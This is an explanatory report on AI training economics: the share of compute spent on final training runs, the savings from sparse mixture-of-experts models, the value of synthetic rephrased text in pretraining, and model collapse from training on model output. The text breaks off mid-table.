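Only 9.6% of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Cancelling OpenAI's final runs would have saved about $480 million out of $6.8 billion, reducing spending by a factor of 1.08.

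The full saving from ending retraining lies somewhere between 1.08-fold and 3.5-fold, because some experiments only prepare for large training runs and would stop with them. But developers would need new experiments to learn how to extend models well.

They also already build on existing models. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 and its other early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 1% to 30% of the compute that had gone into those base models. Trask therefore exaggerates in describing an industry that rebuilds the library for every new shelf.

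FlexOlmo adds separately trained expert modules to a public model. By the 6ND formula, adding one subject took roughly 8% as much compute as pre-training the public model. However, when Ai2 added experts to OLMo 2, the combined model took 2.5 times as much compute to run as the single model it beat. If a developer uses 2/7 of its compute to run models, stopping all training would cut its total compute by a factor of 3.5. If running the models then took 2.5 times as much compute, the total would fall only to 5/7 of the original, a factor of 1.4.

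Ensembles also take more compute to run. Merging models by averaging their weights does not, but in the *Altair-Nidhogg* test the merged models kept only part of the specialists' gains. A developer that wanted the rest would have to go back to joint training.

### What sparse models save in practice

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute mixtures of experts save. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models and compared how much compute mixtures of experts and dense models needed to reach the same loss.

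A larger test used a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 0.85 billion for each token. After training on 1 trillion tokens, it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters using about a seventh of the compute. Since the sparse model uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token, the librarian analogy would predict a 20-fold saving. The actual saving was smaller because a dense model with all 17.5 billion parameters would have been better than the sparse one.

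Tian and colleagues found that loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank, down to the lowest share they tried, 0.8%. But the benefit diminished. For a training budget of 10^22 operations and their preferred size of expert, their fitted law comes to roughly

saving = (A + 0.0163)^(−0.65)

where A is the share of experts that each token uses. Once A is well below 0.0163, reducing it further has almost no effect. The exponent grows with compute and reaches about −1.01 at 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of the largest known training run.

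| Share of experts used per token | Saving at 10^22 operations | Saving at 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 times | 9 times |
| 3.1% | 7.2 times | 22 times |
| 1% | 10.6 times | 39 times |
| 0.1% | 13.9 times | 59 times |
| Approaching zero | 14.5 times | 63 times |

The last column is a long extrapolation, since the budgets in the main experiments reached only 3 × 10^20 operations. The limit in the bottom row is also partly an assumption, because Tian and colleagues chose a formula that levels off. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests smaller gains at scale. It concludes that adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents, so the saving would be a roughly fixed multiple.

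Leading open models already use only about 3% of their parameters per token. Kimi K2 used 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives 32 billion out of 1 trillion for its successor, Kimi K2.6. V4-Pro is also at 3%, so these developers seem to have settled there for now. By Tian and colleagues' law, going from 3.1% to almost nothing would cut compute by a further factor of two to three. If that factor replaces the 4,000 to 39 million in Trask's formula and his other factors stay the same, the total reduction is 70 to 420 times.

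### Why developers stop at a few per cent

Part of the reason is hardware. At Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion parameters (*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*). When they counted only arithmetic operations, the sparsest models they considered, with 98.5% of parameters inactive, were always best. They then calculated what four servers of NVIDIA B200 chips could train in five days. Beyond 96% inactive, the chips ran too inefficiently to complete the training the scaling law called for. The best model for that cluster was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's.

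*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons why very sparse models waste chip capacity. The router has more experts to score, the chips exchange more messages, and the work breaks up into small calculations that GPUs handle poorly. If an expert receives only a few tokens at a time, reducing the number of operations no longer saves time. Researchers can build very sparse models, and a design called PEER chooses from more than a million tiny experts, but that doesn't mean such models run efficiently. Trask himself notes that GPUs work better with less sparsity, and he hopes that analog chips will handle sparse models better.

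*Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) may have the closest design to his sections, books and pages. Each token follows one path through a branching tree, and with 13 levels of branches, more than 99% of the units in the tree-structured layers stay inactive. The layers' running time fell, but by less than the number of operations, because the chips performed fewer operations per second.

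Attention also limits the savings, because dividing experts into smaller parts does not change the attention layers. Tian and colleagues found that sparse models do best when attention takes 30% to 40% of the operations. Starting from that split, eliminating all of the experts' compute would cut the total by at most 2.5 to 3.3 times. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that very sparse models should devote relatively more compute to attention, which would lower this limit. Cutting compute by thousands of times would therefore also require attention to use much less compute.

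Serving many users at once also reduces the benefit. Each token needs only a few experts, but different users' tokens need different ones, so the chips load nearly all the weights from memory at each step. For Kimi K2.6, that is about 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI calculates that moving data, not arithmetic, limits how fast the model can write answers.

Sparsity doesn't ease the shortage of text either. According to Tian and colleagues' fitted formulas, a compute-optimal sparse model trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense one when both use 10^22 operations. A developer that uses the saved compute for further training will run out of text sooner.

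### How quickly does AI become more efficient?

None of this rules out a millionfold saving over a longer period and from many sources. Trask says software alone makes AI about 86% cheaper each year, roughly a sevenfold saving. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate of about six times a year for algorithmic progress, with wide uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has given a higher figure. At six times a year, a millionfold saving would take almost eight years. At three times a year, it would take between 12 and 13 years.

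It is unclear how much of this progress comes from better algorithms. A small model can learn from text that a larger one generated, and Epoch AI has asked whether the small model's training compute should then include the larger model's. For example, Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. A model trained on those exchanges may look very efficient, but only because its training compute leaves out what Anthropic used to train Claude. Estimates based on how little compute later models need to match earlier ones can therefore overstate how fast the compute needed to train the best models is falling.

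Trask calls a model 90% waste if the next version does the same work with a tenth of the compute. But nobody could have used the better method before someone discovered it, and developers use much of their research compute to look for such methods. Everyone who comes afterwards does save compute, but that doesn't show that the first developer could have used less.

### What GPT-5 shows about demand for chips

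OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Trask sees this as a sign that the company now cares more about efficiency than scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar reading, that "scaling is dead", and notes that pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations if the earlier trend had continued.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a more specific explanation. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later training stages. New methods for training models to reason then made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further could now be matched by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on further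 training.

That is a roughly ninefold saving, so Trask is partly right. But Epoch attributes the small training run mainly to haste. OpenAI faced strong competition, especially in programming, and lacked the time, experiments and data to apply the new methods to a larger model. Developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

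Trask also warns that one software release could make demand for GPUs collapse. So far, spending on compute has risen. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it relies on indirect signs, such as the number of tokens Google processes.

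Efficiency can raise demand for compute as well as reduce it, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, AI became almost 8,000 times more efficient between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5 in 2025. Developers still bought far more chips over those years.

Large chip orders don't prove that the chips will be needed, since companies base them on forecasts that Trask thinks are wrong. A sudden enough saving in compute could still leave data centres idle for a while. But if demand kept growing at its recent rate, that growth would cancel out a hundredfold saving in about two years and a millionfold saving in six.

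## What does text written by models add to human text?

In small experiments, adding human documents rewritten by one model improved another model as much as having 1.5 to 1.8 times as many human documents would. Rewriting adds no facts, but it can make the facts in a text easier to learn. Some of the reported gain comes from the rewriting model, which has usually trained on far more text than the model that learns from it. There is less evidence that a model benefits from its own rewriting, and the pre-training experiments that test this use models with at most 3 billion parameters.

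### Rephrasing, expanding and writing from a prompt

Synthetic data is training text written by a model. The most common way to produce it is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a document in another style. Suppose a town's news page has the line "Bridge SHUT since 3 March, council says cracks!!" A model could keep the facts and rewrite this as "The council closed the bridge on 3 March because of cracks", or as a question about why the bridge closed, followed by the answer.

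A developer with only a few documents can use a model to write many more that connect the facts in them. Suppose a bridge closed on 3 March, according to one page, and is the quickest way to the hospital, according to another. A model could write that ambulances have needed a slower route since 3 March. Neither page contains that fact, but it follows from the two together. EntiGraph, a method from 2024, has a model list the people, places and things in a document, then write new text about how they relate. It is meant to teach an existing model the contents of a small, specialized collection.

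A model can also write from a prompt alone, such as "Write a textbook chapter for 14-year-olds on why bridges crack." Without a source document, the facts have to come from what the model learned in training. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, points out that this approach depends on large models such as GPT-4, with their costs and quirks. Rephrasing can use a much smaller model because the source contains the facts.

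### Rephrased web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase passages from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. Half of the tokens were original text and half were text rephrased as questions and answers. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of general understanding and five of specialized knowledge.

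| Human text available | General tests | Specialized tests |
|---|---|---|
| 85 billion tokens of C4 | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| 170 billion tokens of C4 | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| 85 billion tokens of C4, plus rephrased versions | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| 1 trillion tokens from other sources, read three times | 47.4% | 45.6% |

Doubling the human text changed both averages very little, while adding rephrased versions raised them by about 2 points. But the rephrased text had the same question-and-answer format as many of the tests. In a smaller experiment with 35 billion tokens of C4, training with question-and-answer versions gave a score of 45.0% on the specialized tests, compared with 40.8% for Wikipedia-style versions of the same pages. Most of that difference came from one biomedical test. The models trained with rephrased text were slightly worse at predicting new C4 pages than those trained on C4 alone.

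Maini and colleagues concluded that synthetic data speeds up pre-training but can't teach new knowledge. Their models were too small to test this well, since all of them scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Rephrasing 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, more than twice what training one of the models took, although a developer can reuse the text for later models.

NVIDIA used rephrasing on a much larger scale to build *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. A model with 12 billion parameters wrote 1.9 trillion of those tokens. It rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors, and turned high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. It produced about 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text from about 450 billion tokens of high-quality pages.

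Su and colleagues compared this with plain repetition by training two models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one on eight passes through the good pages. For the other, they replaced four of those passes with synthetic text, which raised average accuracy on ten tests from 55.8% to 56.7%. Accuracy on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, barely changed (53.4% to 53.6%). The gain is small, and it is over a weak baseline, because repeated text loses much of its value after about four passes.

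Rewriting the poor pages raised the average from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2% to 47.1%. The team suggested that rewriting might have introduced false information, but they did not check the facts in the rephrased text.

Later datasets improved on this one. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by Datology AI, reports that models trained on the company's synthetic dataset scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than models trained on NVIDIA's. The company has an interest in that result, and comparing two synthetic datasets doesn't show how much either adds to human text.

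### Writing 32 versions of each document

A more direct test is to fix the amount of human text and keep adding synthetic versions of it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute, the same set-up as the team's earlier work on ensembles. A well-tuned model with 300 million parameters, trained on the human text alone, reached a loss of 3.55. The researchers then had Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia.

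The loss fell steadily as they added versions and levelled off near 3.41. They measured the loss on ordinary web text, so practice with a test's format can't explain the improvement. Unlike Maini and colleagues, they tuned the proportions of human and synthetic text and the number of passes over each, and they started with far less human text.

The same rephrases helped more when the researchers joined all the versions of a document into one, with the original at the end. A third method worked even better. The researchers cut each document into 33 pieces, had Llama explain at each cut how the next piece follows from the text before it, and inserted these explanations, which made the document several times longer.

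| Synthetic text added to 200 million human tokens | Synthetic tokens | Equivalent amount of human text | Gain on three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate rephrases of each document | 3.7 billion | 1.48 times | 5 points |
| The same rephrases joined into one document | 3.7 billion | 1.64 times | 6 points |
| 32 explanations inserted into each document | 2.2 billion | 1.80 times | 9 points |

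The second column is calculated from the average lengths of the rephrases (708 tokens) and explanations (424 tokens). The separate rephrases helped as much as 96 million more tokens of human text, so each of their tokens was worth about 2.6% of a human one. Each token of the explanations was worth about 7%. A mostly synthetic dataset can therefore have a huge token count and still be worth little more than the human text it was made from.

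Joining the rephrases into long documents helped mainly because it allowed more training. The model could make 32 passes over the human text before it overfitted, compared with 16 when the rephrases were separate. When Kim and colleagues used the same training settings for both, the joined documents still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

Another way past the plateau is to generate text that targets what the model being trained still gets wrong. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that retrains the model that writes the text whenever the model being trained stops improving. The system rewards text that stays true to the source and covers what the model being trained hasn't yet learned.

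### What share of the text should be synthetic?

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Their human text came from Common Crawl, and a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the synthetic text. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web pages. But on the larger datasets, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster.

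The mixture probably works better because each kind of text supplies what the other lacks. Rephrased pages state things clearly but contain few of the typos, odd layouts and foreign words found in real text. Kang and colleagues found that words missing from a training set caused much of the loss on their tests, and that no single kind of text covered them all.

The model also wrote textbook chapters from keywords. Models trained only on these chapters did much worse than models trained on web pages. Models trained on a mix of one third chapters and two thirds web pages did better than models trained on web pages alone once the dataset exceeded about 20 billion tokens.

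The 5- to 10-fold speed-up probably overstates what a developer would gain. The comparison used unfiltered web pages, and rephrasing them into clear English works partly as a filter, but developers already filter their data. The figure also leaves out the compute needed to write the synthetic text.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include that cost in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. If a share R of the D training tokens is rewritten text, they put the total compute at

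C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

where N is the number of parameters in the new model and N_r the number in the model that rewrites. The factor of 4 covers about 2N_r operations to read each token of the source and 2N_r to write each new one. They predict the loss with an extended scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The floor E now depends on the share of rewritten text, and F is a penalty for repeating the T available tokens of human text.

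For most of these experiments, Roberts and colleagues used rewritten pages from FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. Its makers chose the prompts and the writing model after many trial runs of 21 billion tokens each (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). When human text was plentiful, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. The share grows because larger compute budgets allow larger models, and rewriting takes little compute compared with training them. To check the prediction, Roberts and colleagues trained models with 22 billion parameters on 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text, and the model with 32% did best on general text.

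| Human text | Synthetic text | Best share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Pages rephrased in clear English | About 30% | Kang and colleagues |
| Plentiful | Questions and answers | About 50%, falling towards 30% at larger scale | Kang and colleagues |
| Plentiful | Textbooks | Often under 5%, rising with scale | Kang and colleagues |
| Plentiful | Rewritten pages, counting the cost of writing | Under 10%, rising to 32% with compute | Roberts and colleagues |
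| 5 billion tokens | Rewritten pages, counting the cost of writing | 13%, rising to 71% with compute | Roberts and colleagues |
| 200 million tokens | 32 versions of each document | 75% to 90% | Kim and colleagues |

The common advice to use about 30% synthetic text applies to developers who still have plenty of human text. Once they run short, each synthetic token replaces a human token that the model has already seen many times, rather than a new one, so a much larger share of synthetic text makes sense.

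### Is synthetic text only a compressed copy of its source?

Trask and Strahm, who argue for unlocking private data, object that synthetic data is only a compressed form of the data it came from. Information theory supports part of this objection. Let W stand for the facts about the world, X for a collection of human text, and Y for new text that a model produces from X alone. The data processing inequality then states that

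I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I(W; X) is the amount of information, in bits, that X contains about W. Having both texts is no better than having the original, since I(W; X, Y) = I(W; X). A model could rewrite a hospital's records a thousand times without revealing anything about a patient who isn't in them.

However, the inequality measures what an ideal reader with unlimited time could work out from a text, not how much a real model learns from it. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, so the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" adds no information in this sense, but it saves anyone who needs the factors the work of finding them. Similarly, the sentence about ambulances adds no information to the two pages about the bridge and the hospital, but a model may process those pages billions of tokens apart and never connect them.

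Ensembles learn more from the same text than a single model does, so ordinary training must leave some of the text's information unused. Synthetic text can also help, by presenting known facts in forms that a model learns more from.

The new form has to preserve the meaning, though. Maini and colleagues also tried replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random, which worked far worse than rephrasing. In Kim and colleagues' long documents, the model learned more when the original page came after its rephrases than before them. They suspect that the model learns more from reconstructing a detailed page from vaguer versions than from summarizing a page it has just seen, because reconstruction is harder.

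Trask and Strahm's objection holds for facts that no available text contains. For example, rewriting existing text cannot supply the results of an unpublished experiment. The objection is much weaker against using synthetic text to help models learn more from the text developers already have.

The inequality also assumes that the new text comes from X alone. If the writing model has trained on other text, Z, what it writes can carry facts from Z that X lacks. The limit then becomes

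I(W; X, Y) ≤ I(W; X, Z)

and the student can learn things that its own human text never mentioned.

### Gains from a stronger teacher

In most experiments, Z is very large. Llama 3.1 8B, which generated the text for Kim and colleagues, had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the amount of human text its student received.

Some of that outside knowledge reaches the student model. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the gain on the general tests came from one test, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The researchers suggested that the rephrasing model had corrected such misconceptions while rephrasing the text.

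The pattern is clearer in Roberts and colleagues' large models. SmolLM2, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewrote the pages, had trained on a lot of code, which was scarce in the students' human text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text.

| Test text | Student, human text only | Student, 32% rewritten text | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
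| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Reddit posts | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Code alone accounts for a third of the average improvement. On ordinary web pages, rewritten text made no difference.

The student trained with rewritten text had a lower loss than its teacher, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 sources, although training it took about a tenth as much compute. A student can therefore do better than its teacher. But this student had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, and even the version trained only on human text had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on six sources.

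Larger teachers mostly don't produce better students, which suggests that students don't mainly absorb their teachers' knowledge. Maini and colleagues found that models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters wrote more useful text than one with 13 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a teacher with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8 billion one and sometimes worse. According to Roberts and colleagues, the *BeyondWeb* team saw little further benefit from teachers above about 3 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also found that a student five times larger gained more from the same teacher.

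These results suggest that rephrasing is a fairly simple skill and that much of its benefit comes from the new wording. They aren't conclusive, because even the small teachers had trained on far more text than their students.

### A model as its own teacher

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so synthetic text can help it much only if the gains don't depend on one. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tests for such gains by using no outside models. A model first learns how related documents in its training data differ, then uses this knowledge to write new documents from existing ones. Ordinary training treats each document separately and can miss these relationships. Roberts and colleagues report that a model with 3 billion parameters still benefited from the new documents.

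Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test with rewriting. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, had it rewrite those pages, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, used to teach the first model to follow the instructions. The samples contained about 0.1% as much text as the web pages, too little to transfer much knowledge.

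They did this with models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, using enough compute for between 3 and 24 passes over the human text. Models trained only on human text started to overfit after three passes. At every size, the best mixture beat the best human-only model on general text. At 3 billion parameters, rewritten text improved mathematics and programming at every amount of compute, but it improved question answering only when there was enough for more than six passes.

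The compute budgets exclude training the first model, which takes as much compute as one extra pass. This doesn't undermine the result, because the models trained only on human text were already overfitting and would not have benefited much from another pass. A more serious concern is that those models may have had too little regularization. In their 2025 study, Kim and colleagues could train models for 8 to 16 passes over their text with strong weight decay. Rewriting might have a smaller advantage over models trained that way.

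Kim and colleagues did not test self-teaching, because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't follow instructions, but they cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at a factual task by training on its own rephrases. They also compared rephrasing with self-distillation, the single-teacher method from their 2025 study, in which the teacher writes without a source document. Self-distillation helped single models but not a large ensemble, whose estimated limit was 3.32 with it and 3.31 without. Rephrasing lowered the limit by at least 0.12, equivalent to about 1.5 times as much text. Rephrasing thus adds something that combining models doesn't, though part of the gain may come from Llama's outside knowledge.

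For a frontier model, training on this much synthetic text would take more compute than generating it. Rephrasing every document in 10 trillion tokens of human text 32 times would produce about 186 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters could write them with at most 8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the compute in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Training a model with 0.5 trillion parameters on them once would take about 5.6 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than that run. Using a model of that size to write the rephrases as well would take another 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations, depending on whether it processed each document once or again for every version.

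If a 1.8-fold saving held at that scale and demand for text grew 2.2-fold a year, the shortage would be delayed by about nine months. Simple rephrasing would delay it by about six months. The benefit could be smaller for a developer whose model generates its own training text. None of these experiments followed a model through several rounds of training on its own output.

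## Does training on model output make models worse?

Training on model output makes models worse when that output replaces human text over several generations. Most experiments find that the harm stays limited when developers keep the human text and add model output to it. About a tenth of English web pages now show signs of AI authorship, but there is no clear evidence that this has damaged commercial models.

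### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is a decline in quality and variety over several generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve, is a simple case. Suppose someone measures the heights of n people, fits a bell curve to them, draws n new heights from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

The maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance, a measure of spread, to the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is on average too small, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. If the true variance is σ², the expected variance after g generations is

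σ²((n − 1)/n)^g

| Sample size | Variance left after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With samples of 100, the expected variance halves in about 69 generations. In the original population, about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. With half the variance, only one in 45,000 is that far from it.

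Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but the variance still shrinks towards zero over successive generations. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one generation of each leaves only 0.75 of the original variance. In most chains of generations the variance therefore shrinks towards zero, while large growth in a few keeps the average unchanged. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that with a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even when its estimate is unbiased.

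Words can disappear in a similar way. Suppose each model reproduces the word frequencies of its training text exactly and writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random. A word that occurred once in the original text has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, and then no later model can produce it. The chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is 84%, compared with 18% for a word that occurred ten times in the original text and practically zero for one that occurred 100 times.

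*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it first occurred. For a bell curve, the spread reaches zero after roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples drawn in each generation. Sampling error alone would therefore take a very long time to ruin a model trained on a large dataset. Real models also have other errors, because no network represents language exactly and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

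### From church towers to jackrabbits

In a *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation for every 64-token block. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this for up to nine generations.

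The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on real Wikipedia text. It was 115 before the further training and 34 after training on the real articles. For later generations trained only on model output, the researchers reported a loss of performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means an increase on 34, those models ended up between 54 and 62, much worse than after training on the real articles but better than with no further training. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

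The text got much stranger over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Part of the damage probably came from beam search, the method the researchers used to generate text. It looks for a highly likely continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it discards uncommon wording at every step. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases might be to blame, but penalizing repetition doubled the perplexity.

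### Adding model output instead of replacing human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that model output is added to the existing web and doesn't replace it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens. They trained one series of models by replacing the previous dataset with each model's output, and another by adding the output to all the earlier data.

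Replacing the old data with new model output raised the loss with each generation, while adding the output to the old data kept the loss level or lowered it. Replacing the old data with enough new output to match the size of the accumulated dataset slowed the increase but didn't stop it, so keeping the original text mattered, not just having more text. The original text, TinyStories, was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people.

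The researchers explained the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the first model's expected error, which depends on the noise, the number of parameters and the number of examples. After n generations, the error is

- with replacement: cn
- with accumulation: c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of new error. If the new data is added to the old instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. However many generations there are, the total added error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from the first batch.

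The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The values in the middle column are approximate and apply to a developer who discards the old data but generates a larger dataset each time.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

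Although the harm is limited in this calculation, the first model, trained only on the original data, is still better than any later generation. Accumulation may have lowered the loss of some language models only because a larger dataset meant more training steps.

Accumulation also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, the error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still differed from one another in broad ways but lost details such as glasses.

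### Can a small share do lasting harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10, but a model's output averages 11. If 10% of a dataset is model output, the dataset's average approaches 10.1 as it grows, so adding more data in the same proportions won't remove the error.

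For linear models with many more parameters than examples, their formula puts the extra squared error at roughly

pΔ²

where p is the synthetic share and Δ² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. The extra error vanishes only if p does. Other researchers cite this work as evidence that even 1% synthetic data causes collapse. By the formula, 1% does cause lasting harm, but only about a hundredth as much as purely synthetic data would.

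The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as a developer adds data. Error could stay bounded over generations even if each additional token reduced it less than a token of human text would, which in the scaling law would mean a higher floor on error.

How long the harm lasts depends on the kind of mistakes in the synthetic data. In the accumulation calculation, the mistakes are random and shrink if each generation has more examples. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they are systematic, so they don't cancel out.

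### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four definitions in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and quirks that successive models amplify. Shumailov and colleagues also use the term for an early stage in which a model has lost only some rare cases.

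*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) criticizes experiments that don't match how developers train models, such as those that train on synthetic data alone. Its authors include Schaeffer, who also co-wrote the reply with Gerstgrasser. The paper suggests that many of the catastrophic scenarios in the literature depend on such unrealistic conditions. Milder harm, such as the loss of some rare cases, could still occur under realistic ones.

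The definition also matters for a more recent claim. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a theoretical study in *Physical Review Letters* and says that a single data point from the outside world may be enough to prevent collapse. The bell curve shows how this could work. Suppose each generation fits its curve to n numbers from the previous curve plus the height of one new person. The expected variance then settles at

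2n/(3n + 1)

of the original. For n = 100, that is 66%. The variance no longer goes to zero, so the curve has not collapsed in the extreme sense, but a third of the variance is still missing.

### Ignoring the tokens a model finds easy

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the effect in *ForTIFAI* by changing the training loss. Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

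The method relies on the fact that a model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. The new loss equals the ordinary loss when the model gives the correct token a probability of at most 0.9, and is zero when the probability is higher, so training ignores the most predictable tokens. The developer doesn't need to know which documents are machine-written.

The team tested this in six stages on Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters. At each new stage, the latest model rewrote all the existing text, and the team added a fixed amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. This is a harsher test than accumulation because the rewrites replace the original text.

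The abstract reports that models tolerated 2.3 times more synthetic data, but the study's conclusion gives 1.7 times. The 2.3 figure comes from one test, in which a Llama model answered questions about facts in the first batch of text. With ordinary training, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second generations. With the new loss function, the same drop took three generations.

Wider tests suggest less protection. The table shows average accuracy on grammar, common sense and retained facts for models trained on WikiText-2.

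| Model and loss | Human text only | After five synthetic rounds | Decline in points |
|---|---|---|---|
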